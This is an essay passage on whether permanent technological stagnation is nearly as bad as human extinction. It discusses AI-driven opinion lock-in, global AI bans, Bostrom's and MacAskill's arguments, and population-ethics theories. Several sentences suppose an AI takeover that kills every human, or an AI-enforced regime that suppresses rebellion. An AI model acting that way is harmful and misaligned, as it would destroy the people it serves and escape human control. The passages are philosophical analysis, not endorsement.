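The scenario depends on AI continuing to advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. The criticism is reasonable, because mass unemployment or political conflict could disrupt the investment and supply chains AI depends on, perhaps while voters still had enough influence to change course. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect strong pressure towards disempowerment, but it would be permanent only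 if no interruption came in time.

### Feedback between people and language models

Societies also change because their members disagree. Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from what people write and then influence what people think. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether this feedback loop could leave a whole population with the same mistaken beliefs.

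In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it, tells the AI their current belief, and hears back a summary of what everyone believes. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If

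(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group has no chance of settling on the truth. At or below 1, it is certain to get there eventually. With 100 people and one AI, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

New measurements do not correct the group, because a person's own evidence accumulates steadily while the confidence produced by the loop grows exponentially. Each new fact therefore counts for less than the last. In practice, people might check facts elsewhere or give less weight to a summary of millions of opinions than to what a few friends think, and AI might learn from sources other than people. Qiu and colleagues mention these possibilities but do not know how strongly they would counteract the loop.

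They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including population decline and a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending. On all four, opinion converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the world, so the result shows only that the mechanism can work under favourable conditions.

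The researchers took their real-world data from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

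On the main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which data existed, although some other measures did not confirm one of these turns. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were and how they used the service. All six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but the result was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure.

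Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they do not know why variety fell when it did. People's questions to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, and a year is a very short time. The study gives some reason to watch for narrowing opinion, but very little reason to expect a permanent loss of disagreement. If opinion did narrow greatly, a plateau could last longer because fewer people would want to change it.

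### A plateau without advanced AI

A lasting global ban on advanced AI would remove most of the tools that might make a political order permanent. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to build other things instead. If such restrictions widened until progress levelled off, humans would have to enforce them. The enforcers would grow old, disagree and hand over to successors who might see no point in the rules, and rival governments would be tempted to cheat.

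A ban also has to hold everywhere, every year, because a single successful project could end it for good. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would have an even chance of ending within 69 years. With a 0.1% chance, that would take about 690 years. Most bans would therefore only delay the development of advanced AI.

The enforcers could improve these odds by keeping advanced AI for themselves. The ban would then be a monopoly, and the world might count as technologically mature rather than stagnant, since an obedient AGI could probably develop most other technologies quickly. A regime could keep the world stagnant only if its AI were good enough to control everyone but not to advance science much, and it is unclear whether this could last.

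Without AI of that kind, a plateau is unlikely to last on the longest timescales. Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the more likely humanity is to leave a plateau, either by reaching technological maturity or by collapsing and perhaps going extinct. The risk of extinction from natural disasters is low in any given year. Humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, and with a yearly extinction risk of one in 100,000, it would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving for 300,000. But even a risk ten times smaller would leave practically no chance of surviving for a billion years. People who never learned to live elsewhere would die in any case when the ageing sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

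A low-technology plateau therefore usually ends in extinction or change. It could still last a very long time by human standards, since 10,000 years is about 400 generations. A regime enforced by AI might last far longer, because the technology that suppressed rebellion could also deflect asteroids and carry the regime to other planets.

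## How much each outcome loses compared with the best future

Unlike extinction, a plateau would let many more generations live, even if it eventually ended. Bostrom nevertheless claims that the two losses are comparable because, in his view, both rule out a future so much larger and better that the lives on the plateau matter little in comparison.

### The argument and its figures

The argument has four premises:

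1. If things go well, the future will hold vastly more good than the present.
2. Extinction forfeits all of that future.
3. Permanent stagnation forfeits nearly all of it.
4. An outcome is bad in proportion to the good it forfeits.

If all four are true, extinction is worse than stagnation, but only slightly.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and his comparison supports the premises about the size of the future and about extinction. He wrote that if a possible billion-year history were a single day, civilisation so far would have taken up a fraction of a second. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

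We can use that figure to check Parfit's claim about the gaps. If the smaller war kills 8 billion people and the survivors take 1,000 years to rebuild, during which 10 billion fewer people are born, the total loss is about 18 billion lives. The loss from the war that kills everyone is 10¹⁶ lives, over 500,000 times as many. Using the same figure, Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

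For simplicity, he assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts equally whether the person is alive now or may never exist. Some theories of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, reject these assumptions.

Parfit's comparison gives less support to the premise about stagnation. He was counting years of history, and a plateau could have as many years as a flourishing world. It could even contain all 10¹⁶ lives, since a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years with technology not much better than today's, if nothing killed them first. Bostrom's case against stagnation is that a technologically mature civilization would get far more good out of each unit of matter and energy, and would reach far more of both by settling space. His lower bound for the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life for biological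 humans, or 10⁵⁴ if most future minds run on computers.

### A worked example

In the following invented example, the plateau has 10 billion lives a century and lasts a million years.

| Outcome | Lives | Welfare of each life | Total welfare | Share of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (E) | 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| Plateau (S) | 10¹⁴ | +20 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.25% |
| Flourishing future (G) | 10¹⁶ | +80 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 100% |

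Extinction (E) loses all of G and the plateau (S) loses 99.75% of it, which is consistent with the argument. But the plateau still contains about a thousand times as many lives as there have been in all of history, and they are worth living. If the only choice is between E and S, the value of G is irrelevant. The gap between E and S is small only in comparison with G, so that comparison matters most when someone is deciding how much risk to take for a chance of G.

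The result also depends heavily on when the plateau ends. G is 400 times as good as S because it has 100 times as many lives and each life is four times as good. If the plateau lasted 400 million years it would equal G, and if it lasted the full billion it would be worth two and a half times as much. The plateau can be worth more than G because it has 10 billion lives a century, while G uses Bostrom's cautious figure of a billion people at a time. If both worlds had the same population for the same billion years, the plateau would keep a quarter of G's value, which is a serious loss but far from a total one.

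Stagnation could still lose nearly as much as extinction in two cases. In the first, a flourishing civilisation spreads through space and might have 10³² lives or more, so any plateau on one planet is negligible by comparison. In the second, the plateau ends early, as it probably would in a world with little technology, but then its people die out after a million years and that extinction accounts for most of the loss. The sustainable and equitable society that Cremer and Kemp imagine lasts a billion years, so it looks nearly as bad as extinction only when compared with a future that includes space settlement or digital minds.

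### The value of possible recovery

Nobody living on a plateau could be certain that it was permanent. Suppose it has a 1% chance of ending in recovery, and that recovery leads to the whole of G. That chance is worth

0.01 × 8 × 10¹⁷ = 8 × 10¹⁵,

which is four times the value of the plateau itself. Even a chance of one in 400 would be worth as much as a million years of life on the plateau.

On this arithmetic, how pleasant the plateau is hardly matters. Doubling everyone's welfare for a million years would add as much value as raising the chance of recovery by a quarter of a percentage point. Even if all 10¹⁴ lives were miserable, at −20 each, the plateau would be better than extinction as long as the chance of recovery was above 0.25%. Many people would refuse a million years of misery for a one-in-300 chance of a wonderful future. They may reasonably take this as a sign that happiness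 in one life does not simply cancel suffering in another.

With a 1% chance of recovery, the plateau is still worth only about 1.25% of G. With a 10% chance it is worth about a tenth of G, and with an even chance about half. Most global bans on advanced AI would eventually fail, so their value depends almost entirely on what happens afterwards. If half of the failures led to G and half to extinction, a ban would be worth about half of G, and it would be badly wrong to call it nearly as bad as extinction. The delay itself loses little of G's value, and Bostrom calls even several million years "brief" in this context. The argument that stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction would apply much better to an AI-enforced regime that had closed off every route to change.

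Extinction may not be final either. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks it more likely than not that other animals would eventually evolve a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out. Bostrom is less confident, particularly if the great apes died too, and says a new intelligent species might lack the qualities people have reason to value. AI that killed every human might well kill the apes or keep the planet for itself. The possibility also does little to change how extinction compares with a plateau that ends after a million years, because other animals could evolve a civilisation after the plateau too.

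### Whether a flourishing future would last

G is the value of a future that goes well and lasts, but what extinction and stagnation forfeit is only a chance of such a future. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this chance is worth surprisingly little if the danger to humanity stays high. In his simplest model every century has the same value, *v*, and the same probability, *r*, of ending in extinction. The future is then worth

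*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand times as much.

Thorstad's model challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but it also affects the comparison with stagnation. If a plateau and a flourishing world both face a 20% risk each century, neither is likely to last long enough to accumulate enormous value. If their populations are also equal, the plateau keeps a quarter of the flourishing world's value, because only the quality of the lives differs.

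A plateau loses more if the future it is compared with keeps improving. Thorstad considers a future in which each century's value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one. If the risk is 20% a century, this future is worth 20 present centuries, and an unchanging world with the same risk is worth a fifth of that. If value grows with the square of time, the improving future is worth 180 present centuries, and the plateau is worth about 2% of that. But a plateau might be safer, since many of the worst dangers come from new technology. With a risk of 0.1% a century, it would be worth more than either of the improving futures with a 20% risk.

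People who expect both high risk now and an enormous future usually believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the future is worth about 640 centuries like the present one. If the perils last for fifty centuries, it is worth only about four, because humanity is very unlikely to survive them. Thorstad compares this to facing a 20% chance of death each day. Doing a great deal to survive makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

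Thorstad doubts that there are good reasons to expect the risk to fall so far and so soon. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who expect high risk blame technology. Safety research can also add to the danger. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send them towards it.

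Bostrom has other reasons to think that a mature civilisation would be safe. No disaster on one planet could destroy it once it had many self-sufficient space colonies, it would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and it would have superintelligent advice. Thorstad sets aside the suggestion that AI could end the perils by putting civilisation under one entity able to manage them. That matters here because such an entity might be just as able to lock in a stagnant or oppressive order.

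His argument also requires great confidence that the danger will persist. If there is even a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after two more centuries at 20%, that chance alone is worth about 6,400 present centuries. So the pessimistic model gives good reason to think that a flourishing future is unlikely, but not that its expected value is small. Someone who distrusts calculations that depend on small chances of enormous gains may still reject that conclusion, and will then have less reason to consider the plateau a near-total loss.

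### Whether survivors would recover

Parfit's comparison also assumes that survivors of the smaller war would eventually restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, point out that this depends on how many children people choose to have. If the population stayed at 1% of its former size forever, the smaller war would prevent 99% of all future lives, and killing the last survivors would prevent only the remaining 1%. The larger difference would then be between peace and the smaller war, a view Parfit attributed to most people and rejected.

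Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of population. In the first, social norms determine family size, so a population that falls by half stays at half its former size until the norms change. The second, the Barro-Becker model, is a standard economic account of how parents decide how many children to have. After half the population dies, each survivor has more land and machinery to work with, so wages rise. Parents can then afford more children, but they also lose more pay when they take time away from work. With standard settings, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow in the long run. Only the third, Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, guarantees a full recovery.

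If a war destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages need not change, and economic models usually predict a permanently smaller population. Alexandrie and Eden also calculate that $100 spent on malaria nets and matching investment might add 275 billion future lives if the Barro-Becker model held indefinitely. They warn against taking this estimate literally and question whether the model would hold for so long.

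That caution applies to the objection too. For the population to stay at 1% for a million years, family norms would have to survive many changes in culture and technology. Alexandrie and Eden mention that natural selection for larger families, or rapid growth in machine labour, might bring Malthusian limits back. Their models are a good reason not to assume that every disaster short of extinction is temporary, but over Parfit's billion years a full recovery still seems more likely than a permanent 99% loss.

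Low fertility could also shorten a plateau. The worked example assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, but birth rates in many high- and middle-income countries are already too low to replace the population. If each generation were 10% smaller than the last, a population of 10 billion would fall below 1,000 in less than 5,000 years.

### Surviving and flourishing

Even a long and populous future may turn out much worse than G. MacAskill separates two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the best feasible future. As an illustration, he puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which is close to his own view. Removing all the risk would then gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Raising Flourishing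 from 10% to 12.5% would gain the same 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

These figures make a plateau look less bad, because the future it rules out is worth less. If people can expect only a tenth of G, the plateau in the worked example is worth 2.5% of the future they could otherwise expect. If they can expect only 1% of G, a figure MacAskill also considers, it is worth 25%.

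He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays in the series, expect Flourishing to be low because a single serious flaw can ruin an otherwise good world, and the people in it may not notice. Past societies accepted slavery, and farming today makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. A rich future society might treat conscious digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so the product of five factors averages 1/32, or about 3%.

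Another reason for pessimism about worlds that narrowly avoid extinction is that they may be worse run than most. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with 2% risk and 19% Flourishing, or badly run, with 38% risk and 1% Flourishing. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is probably badly run, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%. MacAskill grants that the opposite correlation is possible, since the conditions that make AI develop dangerously fast might also make the best futures better.

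The Effective Altruism Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025 on whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to improve the futures in which we survive. MacAskill took part in the accompanying *Existential Choices Symposium* with Tyler John, Michael St Jules, Andreas Mogensen and Greg Colbourn. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI takeover that killed every human would not necessarily count as extinction. People who agreed about the danger of AI could therefore vote on opposite sides.

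Several participants accepted that improving the future might matter more, but still favoured preventing extinction because they saw few reliable ways to improve the future. Others thought the future might contain more suffering than happiness, so making survival more likely could do harm. MacAskill thinks the difficulty of making progress is the strongest argument against his position, and he concludes only that work on flourishing is in the same range of priority as work on survival.

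### How much a merely good world is worth

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define percentages of "the best feasible future". A future is worth 50% of the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. In the worked example, a guaranteed plateau is therefore worse than a gamble with a 99.7% chance of extinction and a 0.3% chance of G. They add that someone could rank the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take, because of the risk it imposes on other people.

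Anyone who finds that ranking absurd should reject the assumptions behind it, the most doubtful of which is that value keeps rising in proportion to the number of good lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all free and wonderfully happy, on a restored Earth or beyond it. If value rises in proportion to resources, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. By this reasoning, the utopia loses almost as much as extinction does, just as a drab plateau would.

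The alternative is that value has an upper limit, which good worlds approach as they grow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a world with total welfare *T* has value

*T* / (*T* + 10¹⁵).

The plateau is then worth 0.667 and G is worth 0.999, so the plateau has two-thirds of G's value instead of 0.25%. The difference comes only from how much value extra good lives add to a world that already has many.

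MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, find it intuitive that there is a limit to how much good the universe can contain, but see serious problems with the idea. It makes the value of an act today depend on how well people lived in ancient societies, or on how many aliens are flourishing elsewhere. They also think suffering has no matching limit, because a vast hell seems much worse than a small one. If only good is limited, and the limit is low, even a minute chance of an enormous hell could make human survival bad in expectation. Extinction would then forfeit nothing of value, which would remove a premise of the argument that stagnation is nearly as bad.

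MacAskill and Assadi mainly criticise "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule works best if nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. They think many futures would fall in between, for example because groups with different values might divide up the resources of space. In one of their cases, a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through lost diversity and greater authoritarian control. Following maxipok would mean creating the government, even though the future's expected value would be 95% of its potential with the government and 99% without it.

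A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post presenting the same argument, replied that most lock-ins away from the best outcomes would lose more than 90% of the future's value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. If value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, the plateau in the worked example is clearly an existential catastrophe. With the upper limit used above, the plateau loses only a third of that value, too little to count as one at either threshold Greaves suggests.

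## How theories of population ethics rank the outcomes

Most of the calculations so far have added up the welfare of everyone who would ever live. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to compare populations, and some alternatives rank a contented plateau below extinction. These alternatives are also impersonal views, so they count unborn people too, but they differ on how to combine the value of their lives.

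In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) works out what most of these theories imply about human extinction. The theories rank outcomes, but they do not by themselves determine what anyone is permitted to do.

To test the theories, suppose the hypothetical plateau of 10¹⁴ lives has three versions. Average welfare is +20 in the good version (as before), +3 in the drab version (where lives are barely worth living), and −5 in the miserable version. The flourishing future, G, still has 10¹⁶ lives at +80. Extinction adds no lives, and for now only human lives count.

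### Adding up welfare

On the total view, a future with *n* lives at welfare levels *w*₁ to *w*ₙ has the value

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

The good plateau has a value of 2 × 10¹⁵, the drab one 3 × 10¹⁴, the miserable one −5 × 10¹⁴, and extinction 0. A plateau is therefore better than extinction whenever its average welfare is above zero.

The sum of welfare doesn't depend on how evenly people share it. The good plateau would have the same total if a trillion people were at −100 and the other 99 trillion averaged just over +21. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), by MacAskill, describes an extreme version of this problem, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It says that a world with any number of terrible lives is better than a world of bliss if it also contains enough lives that are barely worth living.

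*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 2004) states the original repugnant conclusion, that for any world of, say, ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. In Parfit's example, these people never suffer, but they have nothing except "muzak and potatoes", muzak being bland background music. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2025) uses smaller numbers, comparing ten people at welfare 10 with 101 people at welfare 1. The second group has the larger total welfare, 101 to 100.

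A long enough drab plateau would beat G in the same way. With 10 billion lives a century at +3, it would overtake G after about 2.7 billion years, which is longer than the Earth is likely to remain habitable. With 30 billion lives a century, it would take less than 900 million years. Parfit accepts that limited resources would prevent anyone from facing the extreme form of this choice, but thinks we can still test a principle against a case we can imagine. The web page *Population Ethics* adds that the total view need not favour the largest possible population in practice, since a bigger population may have worse lives.

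Some defenders think the Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant only because people picture it badly. The forum post *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* argues that people fail to imagine what a life just above zero is like. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, concedes that some people like us would find a life of muzak and potatoes worse than nothing, and asks readers to imagine psychologically simpler beings instead. But he rejects the related suggestion that we merely fail to grasp large numbers, because we don't need to picture any particular number to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough.

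A better defence is that the conclusion follows from steps that are hard to reject. Parfit's example starts with some number of people at level 100. The first step raises them all to 200 and adds a million times as many people at level 1, whose lives are worth living. That seems to be an improvement, since everyone in the original group gains and nobody loses. The second step redistributes so that everyone is at level 2. This almost doubles the total and removes inequality, which also seems to be an improvement. If both steps make things better, a vast population at level 2 is better than the original one at level 100.

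In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022), Budolfson and Spears point to formal proofs that avoiding the repugnant conclusion has drawbacks of this kind, and think that rival theories agree more in practice than people recognize. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues argue that avoiding the conclusion should not be the overriding aim of population ethics.

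### One life and a whole species

Parfit looked for an answer in a choice about a single life. In the Century of Ecstasy, he lives for another 100 years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he lives forever with nothing bad in his life and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. If one day of ecstasy were worth a thousand drab days, the drab life would have the larger total after 100,000 years. Parfit would still choose the century, and he expected many people to agree. He thought the century was better in kind, so no number of drab days could be as good for him.

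What Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism makes this idea precise while still adding up welfare across people. It represents each person's welfare as a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures higher goods, such as deep love or understanding, and *b* measures lower ones. It ranks outcomes by their total *a*, using total *b* only to break ties. The drab plateau scores (0, 3 × 10¹⁴), so it ranks below any world with a positive total of higher goods, however long it lasts. It still ranks above extinction, which scores (0, 0).

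Parfit's choice is likewise between two ways of going on living. Someone who prefers the Century of Ecstasy to the Drab Eternity can consistently prefer the Drab Eternity to dying tonight, because every day of it is worth having. For humanity, the corresponding choice is between a short, brilliant future and a long, drab one. Preferring the brilliant future may be a reason to take some risk for it, but it is not a reason to prefer immediate extinction to permanent stagnation.

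It is also unclear how far one person's preference for a century of life over a million years of sameness carries over to a species. Forethought describes a traditional way of connecting the two, in which we compare outcomes by imagining that we had to live every life in each of them, one after another. Anyone who would find a million years of sameness hard to bear would then have a reason to rank the plateau lower. But each person on the plateau lives only one life, and its childhood, friendships and old age are new to them. A person who chooses the century also gives up only their own later years, whereas a short future for the species means that other people never live.

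What does carry over, I think most readers would grant, is regret at losing the best things altogether.

Parfit extended his preference in this way. The drab world troubled him partly because the experiences and activities "which do most to make life worth living" would disappear from it. He suggested that losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, even if the people affected gain more than they lose.

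The difficulty is that good things differ by small degrees. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and a long series of small steps leads down to muzak. It seems arbitrary to say that, at some step, no amount of the lesser music could make up for losing the better. Parfit admitted that his view sometimes seemed "crazy" to him.

Parfit's later reply relies on imprecise comparisons. He compares a life as a fairly successful writer with a life as a doctor. It may be that neither is better. A slightly more successful writing life would clearly be better than the first writing life, but it may still not be better than the doctor's. So "not worse than", unlike "taller than", is not transitive. If each small step from Mozart towards muzak leads to a world that is neither better nor worse than the one before, the last world can still be much worse than the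 first. Parfit grants that this is hard to believe of some steps, but finds it easier to believe than the repugnant conclusion.

*Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* judges that Parfit failed to avoid that conclusion. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* objects separately that a life with the best things in it may still be barely worth living because it also contains a great deal of suffering. A plateau with today's medicine and incomes would contain many such lives and few that consisted of muzak and potatoes, so Parfit's reply would help least with the plateau people are most likely to face.

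### Requiring more than a life worth living

Another way to resist the repugnant conclusion is to set a critical level, *c*, which a new life must exceed before it makes the world better. A future then has the value

(*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*).

If *c* is 30, the good plateau scores 10¹⁴ × (20 − 30) = −10¹⁵. It therefore ranks below extinction, although every life in it may be worth living. G scores 5 × 10¹⁷ and still ranks far above both.

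Worse, the view ranks the plateau below a world of suffering. Ten trillion lives at −50 score 10¹³ × (−50 − 30) = −8 × 10¹⁴, which is higher than the plateau's score. The view therefore implies that it would be better to add ten trillion wretched people than a hundred trillion people whose lives are good. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Parfit thinks the name is unfair, because people who hold the view would regret that the wretched people existed, but he cannot see how the view could be true.

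Defenders of a critical level can choose a lower one. If *c* is 10, the good plateau scores +10¹⁵ and only the drab and miserable plateaus rank below extinction. But a vast population just above 10 would then be better than a smaller one at 80. The philosopher John Broome finds this acceptable because he supposes lives at the critical level are reasonably good. A critical level also gives weight to long and unified lives. As Mogensen explains, one long life at 10 counts for more than two shorter ones at 5, whereas the total view counts them equally.

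On a softer version of the critical-level view, lives between zero and the critical level make the world neither better nor worse. The good plateau is then neither better nor worse than extinction. Parfit objects that it would then not matter whether those lives were reasonably good or barely worth living, which he calls the callous conclusion.

A critical level could also change how some futures with advanced AI rank. Mogensen discusses the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, in which copies that exist for minutes or hours would do most of the work. Such brief lives could hardly reach a high critical level. A future with a vast number of them might therefore be very good on the total view but catastrophic on a view with a high critical level.

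### Comparing the future with the past

On the average view, the better outcome is the one with the higher average welfare across all lives, past and future:

(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*,

where *n* now includes everyone who has ever lived. Suppose that 10¹¹ people have lived so far, with average welfare of +5. If humanity dies out now, the average stays at 5. The good plateau raises it to almost 20, but the drab one lowers it to about 3.002, because there are a thousand future people for every past one. The drab plateau is therefore worse than extinction, even though nobody on it has reason to regret being born.

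Once the plateau is long, making it longer barely changes the average. Doubling the good plateau to two million years would raise the average by less than 0.01. Anyone who thinks a second million years of good lives would be worth about as much as the first has a reason to reject the view.

The average view also leads to the sadistic conclusion. In Sakamoto's example, ten people are at 10. Adding a hundred people at +1 lowers the average to about 1.8, but adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, so the average view favours adding the person whose life is not worth living. The view also implies that a world with one very happy person is better than a world of 8 billion slightly less happy people, which, as *Population Ethics* observes, almost nobody believes.

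The average view's ranking depends on what the past was like. If past lives averaged +2 instead of +5, the drab plateau would be better than extinction. If animals count, the past average may even be negative, since most creatures that have ever felt anything were wild animals, and many of those died young and in pain. If that average were −10, even the miserable plateau, at −5, would raise it and be better than extinction. Mogensen cites a case from Parfit in which tyrants torment nearly everyone and promise to torment any new children slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children.

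Economists and philosophers have tried to soften the average view by making population size count too. On variable value theories, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a factor that rises with its size but levels off. These theories rank small populations roughly as the total view does and large ones roughly as the average view does. Parfit objects to the levelling off when lives are bad, because the millionth person in agony matters as much as the first.

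*The Saturation View* is a recent attempt to keep the levelling off but tie it to variety. Forethought suggests that good experiences add less value only when very similar ones already exist in enormous numbers, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions. A million years of human life would fall far short of that, so the good plateau would count for almost as much as on the total view. Only a far larger world, such as one filled with copies of a single digital mind, would lose most of its value through repetition. MacAskill thinks the view's greatest weakness is its implication that, if a world already contained enough torment of one kind, adding more would hardly make things worse. He replies that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem, and that if the limit were high, the problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies.

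Perhaps no theory can avoid every conclusion of this sort. Sakamoto constructs a rule that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while satisfying several standard principles, but part of its value falls to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. A population of 10¹⁴ would surely include such a person, and that one person could greatly reduce the value of an otherwise perfect world. This is not much easier to accept than the conclusions the rule avoids.

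### Giving priority to suffering

On negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, and the best outcome is the one with the least of it. If life *i* contains suffering *s*ᵢ, the value of a future is

−(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

Suppose that each life on the good plateau contains 50 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, while each life in G, the flourishing future, contains 81 of happiness and 1 of suffering. If only suffering counts, the plateau scores −3 × 10¹⁵ and G scores −10¹⁶, because G has a hundred times as many lives. Extinction scores zero, so it ranks first, followed by the plateau and then G. Parfit's world of muzak and potatoes, where nobody suffers, ties with extinction.

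The philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, and argued that a negative utilitarian would have to welcome its use. Most philosophers regard this implication as a refutation of negative utilitarianism. Parfit adds that negative utilitarians can't defend their view by saying that no such weapon exists, since they ought to regret that.

Negative utilitarianism favours the end of everything that can suffer more clearly than it favours human extinction. Mogensen notes that the argument for human extinction ignores the animals left behind, whose suffering might increase or decrease once people were gone. An AI disaster that killed every human but spared the wild animals would leave many beings that can suffer.

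Many people who give priority to suffering hold milder views. On one of these, enough lives of extreme suffering outweigh any number of good lives, but lesser suffering can be worth accepting. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on The Weight of Suffering* argues that this view need not make extinction desirable, because a claim about suffering is only part of a theory of value and other parts may favour survival. It also disputes that extinction would be bad if it happened because people chose not to have children. Knutsson, who discusses the case for an empty world, also considers it legitimate to argue for an end to procreation, and he rules out violence.

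Those distinctions matter a great deal for AI, because an AI takeover would be neither voluntary nor peaceful. But the sum of suffering does not explain them. If 8 billion people each endured 1,000 units of suffering while dying, the total would be 8 × 10¹², less than 1% of the suffering on the good plateau. The objection to killing them must rest on something else, such as a duty not to kill or respect for what people want.

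A theory can also give suffering extra weight without giving it absolute priority. In the version of the good plateau with a trillion people at −100, the bad lives add up to −10¹⁴ and the good ones to 2.1 × 10¹⁵. The plateau is worse than extinction only if welfare below zero counts more than 21 times as much as welfare above it. Prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, gives a milder weighting of the same kind, so the distribution of welfare on a plateau matters as well as the average.

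Some egalitarians have a further reason to favour a shorter future. If every inequality between two people is bad and equality has no positive value, each new generation adds to the harm. Mogensen finds these assumptions credible, though other values could outweigh that harm. An egalitarian can avoid the conclusion by counting equality as good in itself. For example, if one person has a welfare level of 10 and 999 people have a level of 20, there are 999 unequal pairs but 498,501 equal ones.

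### Ranking by achievement

Perfectionists value excellence in art, science, politics and other pursuits, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Mogensen illustrates the difference with Achilles, who could choose a short and glorious life or a long and contented one. If *a*ᵢ is the greatest achievement in life *i*, the simplest perfectionist ranking compares outcomes by their highest peak:

max(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ).

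Past achievements count whatever happens next, so on this ranking a plateau is never worse than extinction. It is better if anyone living on it surpasses the best work of the past, and otherwise the two are equal. Parfit argued that perfectionism favours human survival because the greatest achievements would come in later centuries. Even without new technology, a plateau with a thousand times as many people as have ever lived would give poets, composers and mathematicians many chances to surpass past work, unless life there offered only muzak and potatoes.

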